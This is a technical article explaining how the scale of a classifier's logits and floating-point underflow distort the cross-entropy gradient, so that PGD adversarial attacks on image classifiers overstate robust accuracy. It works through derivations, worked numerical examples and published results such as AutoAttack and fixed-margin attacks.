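# Logit scale and the failure of gradient-based adversarial attacks

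## Logits, gradient attacks and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier pick the wrong class. To measure a classifier's robust accuracy, researchers attack every image in a test set and report the share that the classifier still gets right. With the most common attacks, this number depends partly on the overall size of the scores the classifier uses to pick a class, although one would expect it to depend only on which class the classifier picks for each image. The size of the scores can differ by orders of magnitude between two classifiers that pick the same class for every possible input.

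*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reports an extreme case. Pang and colleagues had trained a ResNet-110, a deep image network, with a new loss function as a defence. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy was 90.2% under projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. Croce and Hein then divided all the network's output scores by one million, which changes none of its decisions, and ran PGD again. Robust accuracy fell to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. The larger step had made no difference on the original network. Their own attack, FAB, which does not depend on the size of the scores, reduced the original network's robust accuracy to 0.3%.

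Since the two versions of the network make identical decisions, the same altered images fool both. The 90.2% therefore reflects a failure of the attack, and we can infer almost nothing about the network from it.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For an input x, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers, z_1 to z_K. These raw class scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The gap between the largest logit and the second largest is the top-two margin, written Δ. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

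p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of its probability:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The loss is close to zero when the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Training lowers the loss, and an attacker tries to raise it.

In this example, three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The table shows the effect of multiplying all three logits by the same constant.

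| Multiplier | Logits | Δ | Probabilities | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.402, 0.329, 0.269 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 50, 30, 10 | 20 | 0.999999998, 0.000000002, about 4 × 10^-18 | 0.000000002 |

The first class has the highest probability in every row. The probabilities go from nearly equal across classes to almost entirely on the first class, and the loss falls by a factor of more than a hundred million. The multiplier sets the logit scale. Many papers describe this as dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, so a multiplier of 0.1 is a temperature of 10.

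### Adversarial examples and the PGD attack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example relative to an image x that the classifier labels correctly. A second image x' is adversarial if the classifier assigns it to a different class, its distance from x is at most ε, and it is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

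The distance is usually an l-infinity or l2 norm. Under an l-infinity bound, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031. An l2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it across many. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and moving each by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, well above the l2 bound of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use for the same dataset. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such bounds match real attackers poorly, but defend them because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

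PGD looks for adversarial examples by climbing the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It is a white-box method, which means that the attacker has full access to the network and can differentiate through it. In its l-infinity form the update is

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + η · sign(∇ CE(x_t, y)) )

where η is the step size, ∇ CE is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (the network's weights stay fixed) and Π is the projection. The attack starts at x, or at a random point within the bound around it, and repeats four operations:

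1. Run the network on the current image and compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.
2. Discard the gradient's length. Under an l-infinity bound the attack keeps only the sign of each entry: +1, −1, or 0 where the entry is exactly zero. Under an l2 bound it divides the whole gradient by its l2 norm.
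3. Multiply the result by η and add it to the image. In the l-infinity case, every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η.
4. Project the image back into the allowed set. Under an l-infinity bound this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original, and to the range from 0 to 1. Under an l2 bound the attack shrinks a change that has grown too long back to length ε.

With ε = 0.031 and η = ε/10, a pixel value that starts at 0.500 can reach 0.531 after ten steps in the same direction, and the projection undoes an eleventh step. Mądry and colleagues explain that the second operation uses the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose, since each step covers a known distance whatever the size of the gradient.

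### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

The true robust accuracy at a bound ε is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which no adversarial example exists within ε. Evaluators estimate it by running an attack and measuring the share of images that are classified correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but when the attack finds none, one may still exist. The evaluator still counts that image as robust, so the measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true value but never lower.

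The size of the overestimate depends on how many steps and restarts the attack uses. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly attacked the same network, one of their own, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 89.3% when they restarted the 100-step attack from 20 random points and kept the attack's best result for each image.

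Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of ordinary size. Croce and Hein note that finding the smallest adversarial change is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, and that the existing exact methods do not scale. Researchers can sometimes prove that a network is robust on part of the test set, which gives a lower bound. For one MNIST network, which Zhang and colleagues trained with the aim of provable robustness, Croce and Hein cite a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Their own attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, which is an upper bound. The true robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points, and the 96.38% that the network's developers had published was too high. Bounds this close are rare. Most networks have only an upper bound, and readers cannot tell from it how far it is above the true value.

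Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between a model's true risk and the risk measured with a given attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. They used stronger attacks to find lower bounds on this gap for several published defences. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, scored 75% in the type of evaluation originally used for it and less than 10% under their attack, so more than 65 percentage points of its apparent robustness were due to obscurity.

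### Gradient masking

A gradient attack needs a gradient that leads to adversarial examples. Under gradient masking, such examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that a gradient can become useless because it is too small, points in the wrong direction or is too noisy. Carlini and colleagues stress that none of this means the space of adversarial perturbations has become smaller.

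*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial from SecML-Torch, a software library for attacking models, runs 200 steps of PGD against an MNIST network whose training makes the softmax saturate, so that one class takes almost all the probability and the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes. Accuracy stays at 100%, but it falls to 0% when the same search uses a plain difference of logits as its loss. Adversarial images made on a second network, from which the first had learned, also reduce accuracy to 0%. The demonstration uses only three images, too few to measure robust accuracy, but it shows that adversarial examples existed which the first attack failed to find.

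Masking has been common in published work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the last in part. They also list symptoms of masking. A single large step may beat many small ones, random search may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, or the gradient attack may fail on some inputs even with no bound on the perturbation. A black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, may also do better than a white-box attack, which uses the gradients as well.

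### AutoAttack

Much of the later literature checks its results with AutoAttack, an ensemble that Croce and Hein assembled so that an evaluator would have no parameters to tune. It has four components:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that the algorithm halves when progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on the difference of logits ratio, a loss on which the logit scale has no effect, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
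- FAB repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and looks for the smallest change that crosses it.
- Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, uses no gradients: it alters randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the alterations that help.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, and it was lower by more than ten percentage points for 13.

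Their results include the ResNet-110 from the opening example. APGD-CE left its accuracy at 89.48%, Square Attack at 35.82%, and the other two components at 0.00%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did far better than the gradient-based APGD-CE, which is one of the symptoms of masking that Athalye and colleagues describe. The results also narrow down why APGD-CE failed. It adjusts its own step size, so a badly chosen step cannot explain the failure, and the same search with a different loss succeeded on every image.

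Even this ensemble gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. On a network by Xiao and colleagues, whose outputs jump abruptly as the input changes, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the full ensemble left robust accuracy at 18.50%. Croce and Hein then gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten random restarts, and it reduced robust accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

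### Why rescaling and shifting change no decision

Multiply all logits by a constant α > 0 and add the same constant β to each. For any two classes i and j, αz_i + β is larger than αz_j + β exactly when z_i is larger than z_j. The ranking of the classes survives, and with it the predicted class. (A negative α would reverse the ranking.)

Rescaling the logits leaves the decision unchanged at every input, including every altered image an attacker might try. Of the three conditions that define an adversarial example, only the first, a wrong decision, depends on the classifier. The other two limit the distance from x and the range of pixel values. The original and rescaled classifiers therefore have the same adversarial examples for every norm and every ε, and the same true robust accuracy.

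The argument holds even if α varies between inputs. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this as a defence by multiplying the logits by a random positive coefficient, which makes the scores fluctuate and misleads black-box attackers who rely on them. The same images fool the network with or without the scaling.

Adding β to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(β). This factor cancels, so the probabilities, the loss and the gradient stay the same. Multiplying every logit by α raises each exponential to the power α, which does not cancel. PGD on the cross-entropy loss is therefore affected by the scale of the logits but not by a shift. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) multiplied one model's logits by factors from 10^-3 to 10^3, and the model's accuracy under PGD changed markedly.

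Small logits can also make a defence look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a network whose measured accuracy fell by about 11% when the attacker multiplied the logits by 10. In experiments on datasets with very uneven class sizes, *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021) likewise found that PGD was sensitive to both stretched and compressed logits, while AutoAttack results did not change with the scale.

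Rescaling the logits can change the steps PGD takes, even though the second of its four operations discards the gradient's length. Rescaling changes the relative weight of the wrong classes in the cross-entropy gradient, and hence the gradient's direction. It can also make the gradient so small that it rounds to zero, which leaves the attack no sign to follow.

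## How logit scale changes the cross-entropy gradient

PGD computes each step from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so changing the logit scale can alter the attack only by altering this gradient. The calculations here assume exact arithmetic, in which no number is too small to represent, to separate the effects of the softmax from those of rounding.

### The gradient for rescaled logits

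Multiply every logit by α > 0. The cross-entropy loss becomes

CE_α = −αz_y + log(exp(αz_1) + … + exp(αz_K))

The first term contributes −α∇z_y to the gradient. The logarithm contributes α times the average of all the logit gradients, in which each class counts in proportion to its probability p_i(α) under the rescaled softmax:

∇CE_α = α · ( −∇z_y + p_1(α)∇z_1 + … + p_K(α)∇z_K )

With α = 1 this is the formula that Croce and Hein give. The probabilities sum to 1, so −∇z_y equals the sum of −p_i(α)∇z_y over all classes. After this substitution the correct class cancels and only the wrong classes remain:

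∇CE_α = α · Σ p_i(α) · (∇z_i − ∇z_y), summed over all i ≠ y

Each difference ∇z_i − ∇z_y is the direction that most quickly raises the logit of wrong class i relative to the logit of the correct class y. The attack follows a weighted sum of these directions.

To separate length from direction, let q(α) = 1 − p_y(α) be the total probability of the wrong classes and w_i(α) = p_i(α) / q(α) the share of it that goes to class i. Then

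∇CE_α = α · q(α) · Σ w_i(α) · (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

The shares w_i sum to 1. Written out, w_i is exp(αz_i) divided by the sum of exp(αz_k) over the wrong classes k, which is a softmax over the wrong classes alone. The correct class's logit does not occur in it. The gaps among the wrong classes therefore determine the direction of the gradient, while the lead of the correct class affects only the factor α · q(α) in front. This factor is positive, so it changes the gradient's length and nothing else. (The weighted sum also has a length that varies with α, but it can never exceed the length of the longest single difference.)

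For the logits (5, 3, 1) again, with the first class correct, the table gives the shares of the two wrong classes and the length factor.

| α | Share of the runner-up | Share of the third class | Length factor α · q(α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.0066 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 2 × 10^-9 | 2.1 × 10^-8 |
| 100 | almost exactly 1 | 1.4 × 10^-87 | 1.4 × 10^-85 |

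The two columns of shares change steadily in one direction. The length factor peaks at about 0.17 near α = 0.57 and then falls sharply.

### Large logits

Suppose the model classifies the image correctly, and let r be the runner-up, the wrong class with the largest logit. For any other wrong class i, the ratio of its share to the runner-up's is exp(−α(z_r − z_i)). This ratio tends to zero as α grows, so the direction of the gradient tends to that of ∇z_r − ∇z_y, which is the gradient of the margin loss (the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit). In exact arithmetic, PGD on the cross-entropy loss with very large logits is therefore the same attack as PGD on the margin loss.

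The gradient's length, however, shrinks once α is large enough. When the correct class has nearly all the probability, q(α) is close to exp(−αΔ), where Δ is the top-two margin of the original logits, and the length factor is close to α · exp(−αΔ). The exponential soon shrinks faster than α grows. In the example, increasing α from 10 to 20 doubles the factor α but divides the exponential by about 500 million.

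The gradient vanishes only at images that the classifier still gets right, as Croce and Hein specify when they introduce FAB. If a wrong class already leads, its probability tends to 1 as α increases and the gradient grows in proportion to α, but the attacker no longer needs a gradient for that image.

With more classes, α must be larger before the runner-up dominates. Suppose the logits of all other wrong classes lie 2 below the runner-up's. At α = 1, the runner-up's share is then 48% with ten classes but only 0.7% with 1,000, because the small shares of the other 998 wrong classes add up. The runner-up's share reaches one half when α times the gap equals the logarithm of K − 2, which is about 2.1 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The same logit scale can therefore give a concentrated gradient on CIFAR-10 and a diffuse one on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

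### Small logits

As α falls towards zero, every class's probability tends to 1/K and every wrong class's share of the total wrong-class probability tends to 1/(K − 1), whatever the logits are. The gradient is then approximately α(ḡ − ∇z_y), where ḡ is the average of all K logit gradients. Its length shrinks in proportion to α, far more gradually than the exponential collapse at large α, but its direction no longer indicates which wrong class is close.

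*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) works out the same limit on ImageNet for targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class. It takes the gradient with respect to the features that enter the last layer, where each class has its own weight vector. These vectors sum to roughly zero, so at a high temperature T nearly everything cancels except the target's own vector, divided by T. The attack then raises the target's logit, which suits an attacker who has already chosen a class. In an untargeted attack, the same cancellation leaves only the correct class's vector, with a minus sign. PGD then lowers the correct class's score without moving toward any particular wrong class.

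The same pattern appears in training. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, derive the gradient that updates a network's features. The most probable wrong class dominates this gradient at a low temperature, while all classes contribute about equally at a high temperature. Their formula also contains a factor of 1/T, which corresponds to the α above.

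*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* multiplied the network's logits by ten, which made PGD stronger. This is what one would expect if the logits were small enough to spread the gradient over many classes, since multiplying them moves the weight back to the runner-up class.

### The runner-up and the nearest boundary

A concentrated gradient is often better for the attacker, but the runner-up is not always the easiest class to reach. Croce and Hein estimate the distance to the boundary with class i by treating the logits as linear near the image and dividing the gap z_y − z_i by the size of ∇z_i − ∇z_y. Under an l-infinity bound, this size is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. A class with a lower logit can be nearer than the runner-up if its logit responds more strongly to the pixels.

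A one-pixel example shows how this interacts with the scale. The logits start at (5, 3, 1) and vary linearly with a single pixel value, which the attacker may change by at most 0.025. Brightening the pixel closes the gap between the first and second classes at a rate of 100 per unit, and darkening it closes the gap between the first and third at a rate of 150. Changing the pixel in the opposite direction widens each gap at the same rate. Brightening by 0.020 is enough to change the decision, while darkening would need about 0.027, which is more than the limit.

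- At α = 1 the weighted slope is 0.881 × 100 − 0.119 × 150, or about +70. PGD brightens the pixel and succeeds.
- At α = 0.01 it is 0.505 × 100 − 0.495 × 150, or about −24. PGD darkens the pixel until it reaches the bound, and fails.

The slope changes sign at α ≈ 0.2. The attack finds an adversarial example above this value but misses it below, even though nothing has rounded to zero and the attack takes full-sized steps throughout.

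If the two rates are instead 50 and 200, brightening would need 0.040 and darkening only 0.020, so only the third class is within reach. At α = 1 the slope is about +20, and PGD moves toward the runner-up, which it cannot reach. At α = 0.01 the slope is about −74, and the attack succeeds. Here, any α above roughly 0.7 is too large. No single scale is best for all images. An attack that targets several wrong classes in turn avoids this problem but takes more computation.

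### Step rules and the length of the gradient

The effect of a shrinking gradient depends on how the attack turns the gradient into a step. The sign step and the normalised l2 step both cancel any positive factor, so in exact arithmetic a gradient of length 10^-85 gives the same step as a gradient of length 1 in the same direction. An attack that uses either step therefore keeps taking full-size steps until the gradient rounds to zero, then fails abruptly, and an evaluator who looks only at the size of the perturbation gets no warning.

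Sign steps also limit the effect of the change in direction, because a pixel moves the other way only if the weighted sum changes sign there. In the three-class example, the third class determines the sign at a pixel where the two classes disagree only if its entry is more than exp(2α) times as large as the runner-up's. That factor is 1.02 at α = 0.01, 7.4 at α = 1 and about 500 million at α = 10. In exact arithmetic, raising the scale beyond α = 10 makes practically no further difference to the attack.

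Some implementations of the l2 step add a small constant κ to the norm so that they never divide by zero. If the gradient has length L, the step then has length η · L / (L + κ) instead of η. This makes almost no difference while L is much larger than κ, but the step shrinks to half when L equals κ and becomes proportional to L below that. Suppose κ is 10^-10 and the weighted sum in the example has length 1, so that L is just the length factor. The steps then have these sizes:

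| α | Gradient length L | Step as a share of η |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 × 10^-8 | 99.5% |
| 12 | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 82% |
| 15 | 1.4 × 10^-12 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 8.5 × 10^-17 | 0.00009% |

At α = 15 the attack has almost stopped, even though single-precision numbers can still represent a gradient of 10^-12. The constant, which was meant to prevent numerical failure, causes it here before the gradient would underflow.

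An unnormalised step adds η times the raw gradient, so its length is proportional to the gradient's. In the example, such a step is more than six million times shorter at α = 10 than at α = 1. It is also about 20 times shorter at α = 0.01 than at α = 1, so the attack weakens at both ends of the range. A larger η cannot fix this at large α. At α = 10, the length factor is about 5 × 10^-4 for an image with a margin of 1 and about 4 × 10^-17 for one with a margin of 4, so a step size that works for one image is useless for the other. The gradient also grows steeply as the attack closes the margin, so a step size large enough to get started would then overshoot.

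### Rescaling a trained network

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* tests the scale effect most directly, by multiplying a network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The network was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Its accuracy under PGD varied across this range, but its accuracy under the paper's own attack, SI-PGD, stayed stable because SI-PGD replaces the logits with quantities that do not depend on their scale. The paper shows both results as curves and gives no accuracy figures for 0.001 or 1,000. Its general attack settings are an l-infinity bound (ε) of 8/255, 20 steps and a step size of ε/4, but it does not explicitly say that they apply to this experiment.

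The paper's figures for TRADES networks at their ordinary scale indicate how much of the effect could come from the gradient's direction alone. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 kept an accuracy of 55.23% under PGD on the cross-entropy loss and 52.67% under PGD on the margin loss. Since the margin loss is the limit for large α, multiplying this network's logits by a large α should, in exact arithmetic, lower the first figure to about the second. The corresponding figures for a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, are 58.04% and 56.32%. A large multiplier should therefore lower accuracy by about two percentage points on either network, and if accuracy rises instead, rounding must be responsible.

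The paper explains only the effect of large multipliers. For two classes, it shows that a large enough α brings the correct class's probability arbitrarily close to 1, and that the gradient then vanishes. Its suggested threshold, αΔ of at least 100,000, is much stricter than necessary, since αΔ = 20 already reduces the wrong class's probability to 2 × 10^-9. With α = 1,000, only images with a margin Δ of at least 100 would meet that threshold. The equal weighting of the wrong classes can explain the effect of small multipliers.

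Xuan and colleagues obtained much larger differences by changing the temperature during training. They trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and attacked all of them at a temperature of 1, with an l-infinity bound of 8/255. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had the following accuracy under 20-step PGD and under the C&W attack, which is based on the margin loss:

| Training temperature | PGD | C&W |
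|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 94.29% | 37.32% |

They attribute the high PGD figures to a gradient that is small and has no clear direction. It lacks a clear direction because training at a high temperature places an image's features at similar distances from all the wrong classes. They add that the robustness does not extend to targeted attacks.

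The derivation above casts doubt on this account. In exact arithmetic, a small gradient cannot weaken a sign step. Equal weighting can weaken the attack, but its effect should be gradual, and accuracy jumps by 90 percentage points between training temperatures of 10 and 30. A simpler explanation is that training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network must produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. The attack then uses these logits undivided, which is equivalent to a very large α, and accuracy would jump when most gradients round to zero. Attacking each network at its own training temperature would test this explanation.

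## What floating-point arithmetic does to the gradient

In exact arithmetic, a sign step keeps its full size however small the gradient is. But a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so as the logits grow, the computed cross-entropy gradient first loses the part that lowers the correct class's logit, then becomes exactly zero at larger margins.

### Rounding and underflow

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, like a number in scientific notation. Single precision, the usual format in deep learning, has 24 such digits, so the next number above 1 is 1 + 2^-23. Results that fall between two representable numbers round to the nearer one, so adding a positive number smaller than 2^-24 (about 6 × 10^-8) to 1 gives exactly 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey et al., 2025) calls this an absorption error.

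Single precision can represent positive values down to about 1.4 × 10^-45, although those below about 10^-38 have fewer significant digits. Values too small to represent round to zero, which is called underflow. A small number that can be represented can still be lost to rounding when it is added to a much larger one.

The exponentials in the softmax can overflow or underflow, as Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) note in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*. In single precision, exp(89) is too large to represent. Standard routines therefore subtract the largest logit from all the logits before exponentiating, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The largest exponential is then exactly 1, so nothing overflows, but the others can still underflow.

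### How the gradient disappears

At α = 10, the logits (5, 3, 1) from the earlier example, where the first class is correct, become 50, 30 and 10. Subtracting the largest gives 0, −20 and −40, whose exponentials are 1, 2.1 × 10^-9 and 4.2 × 10^-18. Their sum rounds to 1 in single precision, so the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0.

The derivative of the loss with respect to each rescaled logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class. The table compares the exact values with the ones a standard routine computes.

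| | Correct class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 10, exact | −2.1 × 10^-9 | 2.1 × 10^-9 | 4.2 × 10^-18 |
| α = 10, single precision | 0 | 2.1 × 10^-9 | 4.2 × 10^-18 |
| α = 100, exact | −1.4 × 10^-87 | 1.4 × 10^-87 | 1.9 × 10^-174 |
| α = 100, single precision | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 10 the attack still has a gradient and takes full-sized steps, but the steps may go in the wrong direction. The exact gradient points along ∇z_2 − ∇z_1, while the computed one points along ∇z_2 alone. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the runner-up's logit at a rate of 30 per unit and the correct class's at 50, the attacker should darken the pixel, because brightening it widens the correct class's lead. But the computed derivative omits the correct class's term, so it is positive and PGD brightens the pixel.

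Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, report that this term is lost at a margin of about 16.6 in single precision. Their margin is the correct class's lead over all the wrong classes combined, which is close to Δ when one wrong class is well ahead of the rest. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the threshold by showing that, in a format with b significant bits, 1 + exp(−m) rounds to 1 once exp(−m) is below 2^-b, or equivalently once the margin m exceeds b · ln 2. In double precision the threshold is 36.7, and an automated search in PyTorch confirmed this by producing the fault with logits 0 and 37.

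These papers study training rather than attacks, as does *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026), which derives the same leftover wrong-class gradient. Their experiments do not measure how many adversarial examples an attack misses because of the lost term.

In the second stage, the wrong classes' exponentials underflow as well. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives the margins at which this happens. The table's first-stage thresholds come from Maaz's formula, and its second-stage thresholds come from Yu and Xu.

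| Format | Significant digits | Correct class's term lost | Whole gradient zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 11 | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| Single precision | 24 | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| Double precision | 53 | 36.7 | 744.4 |

The value 16.6 occurs twice because single precision has 24 significant bits and, by coincidence, the smallest positive number in half precision is 2^-24. In the example, Δ is 2α, so in single precision the first stage begins at α ≈ 8.3 and the second at α ≈ 52.

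The second threshold is less sharp in practice. Some hardware replaces the smallest numbers with zero, which lowers the single-precision threshold to about 87. Backpropagation to the pixels also multiplies the probabilities by the network's own derivatives. Averaging the loss over a batch of 1,000 images makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller, so it can underflow at a margin about 7 lower.

Once every entry of the gradient is zero, the image stays at its starting point, and the measured accuracy under attack is roughly the clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered images).

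Better software can fix the first stage. Barron and colleagues sum the wrong classes' exponentials separately, so they aren't lost to rounding when added to 1, and compute the correct class's term as the negative of the sum of the others. This keeps the gradient accurate up to a margin of about 88. Maaz found that the repaired softmax can return undefined gradients when the margin is enormous or a logit is minus infinity, and published a version that avoids this. Neither version can recover probabilities that have underflowed.

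Yu and Xu describe only the second threshold because they write every logit as a difference from the largest one. The correct class's gradient is then computed from the wrong classes' terms, so it stays nonzero as long as they do. An evaluator can do the same by subtracting the largest logit before calling the loss function and by differentiating through the subtraction.

### An attack with a fixed margin

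To measure how the margin affects an attack, Yu and Xu ran PGD with the margin held at a chosen value T. At every step they computed the logits and the margin Δ for the current image, multiplied all the logits by c = T/Δ, and took an ordinary step using the cross-entropy gradient. They treated Δ as a constant when differentiating. The rescaled margin equals T for every image, so if they had differentiated through Δ as well, the margin's gradient would have been zero and the attack could not have followed it.

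The network, a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, had a clean accuracy of 84.92%. The attack ran for 100 steps in half precision, with T from about 0.1 to 100. It had no effect when T was above the underflow threshold. Below the threshold, measured accuracy was lowest near T = 1 and rose again as T approached zero. The share of pixels that the attack left unchanged followed a similar curve.

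They plot these results without listing the values, but an ablation in the same paper indicates the size of the gain. Plain PGD reduced accuracy to 55.46% with the original logits and to 53.42% with T fixed at around 1. (The caption names a different defence, but the numbers match the paper's main results for TRADES.) The best T therefore lowered accuracy by about two more percentage points on this network, while a T above the threshold made the attack useless.

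Yu and Xu computed the relative error of a single gradient in half precision for a two-class problem. The error was 100% when T was above the underflow threshold, lowest near T = 1, and higher again for small T. Because the error curve resembles the accuracy curve, they conclude that underflow defeats the attack at large T and that rounding weakens it at small T.

### The optimal margin in theory

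With two classes, the wrong class's probability at a margin of T is 1/(1 + exp(T)). The gradient also contains the multiplier c = T/Δ, so for a given image its length is proportional to

T / (1 + exp(T))

If the numerical error has a fixed absolute size, the relative error is smallest where this expression is largest. Setting its derivative to zero gives T = 1 + exp(−T), so T ≈ 1.28. The expression is 0.278 there and about 3% lower, 0.269, at T = 1, so Yu and Xu's choice of T = 1 is close to optimal by this criterion.

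Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, extend the calculation to any number of classes. They distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks, and images on which the attack has succeeded from those on which it has not. In each case they look for the T that maximises the coefficient of the gradient terms most important to the attack.

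| Attack | State of the image | Coefficient to maximise | Optimal T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Still classified correctly | c(1 − p_1) | Depends on all the logits; 1.28 for two classes |
| Untargeted | Already misclassified | c · p_1 | As large as underflow allows |
| Targeted | Target class not yet in the lead | c(p_1 − p_target) | As large as underflow allows |
| Targeted | Target class in the lead | c(1 − p_1) | Same formula as in the first case |

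Here p_1 is the probability of the leading class after rescaling. In the two middle cases the coefficient keeps growing with T, so T is set to the larger of 1 and λ(z_1 − z_2)/(z_1 − z_j), which keeps the probability of class j just above zero. In this formula λ is the underflow threshold, z_1 and z_2 are the two largest logits, and z_j is the logit of the correct class in an untargeted attack or of the target class in a targeted one.

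The optimum is about 1.14 for the logits (5, 3, 1) and about 2.10 for ten classes with all nine wrong classes tied. When the top two logits are nearly tied and the rest are much lower, this is nearly a two-class problem, so the optimum returns to about 1.28.

These differences matter little in practice. On the TRADES network, Yu and colleagues measured 53.27% accuracy both with T = 1 and with the optimal T recomputed at every step. They tested only untargeted attacks, so their paper offers no experimental support for the formulas for the two targeted cases.

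### Why small margins weaken the attack

Underflow convincingly explains the failure at large T, because the failure begins at a different threshold in each floating-point format. Rounding is a much weaker explanation for the failure at small T.

Floating-point rounding error normally scales with the number being rounded, whereas the theory assumes an error of fixed absolute size, at most 2^-10 in half precision, 2^-23 in single and 2^-52 in double. The spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers shrinks with the numbers themselves, so a gradient six times smaller normally has an absolute error about six times smaller and about the same relative error. This stops being true only near the bottom of the format's range. In half precision, numbers begin to lose digits below about 6 × 10^-5, which pixel gradients can plausibly reach. In single precision the limit is about 10^-38.

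Even with a fixed absolute error, the effect would be tiny. At T = 0.1, the expression T/(1 + exp(T)) is 0.048. If Δ and the logit gradient both have size 1, an error of 2^-23 is about 2.5 millionths of the gradient. Such an error can reverse a sign step only at pixels where the gradient is almost zero.

Yu and Xu's own results are also evidence against rounding as the cause of the weakness at small T. They repeated the fixed-margin attack in all three formats and found a similar pattern in each, apart from the different underflow thresholds. Going from half to double precision reduces the relative rounding error by a factor of about four trillion, so if rounding were the cause, the weakness should have almost disappeared in double precision.

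Small logits change the gradient's direction by spreading the weight over all the wrong classes. This change happens in exact arithmetic and is the same in every format. Suppose there are ten classes, with the runner-up's logit Δ below the correct class's and the other eight logits a further Δ below the runner-up's. The runner-up then gets 95% of the wrong-class weight at T = 5, 25% at T = 1 and 12% at T = 0.1.

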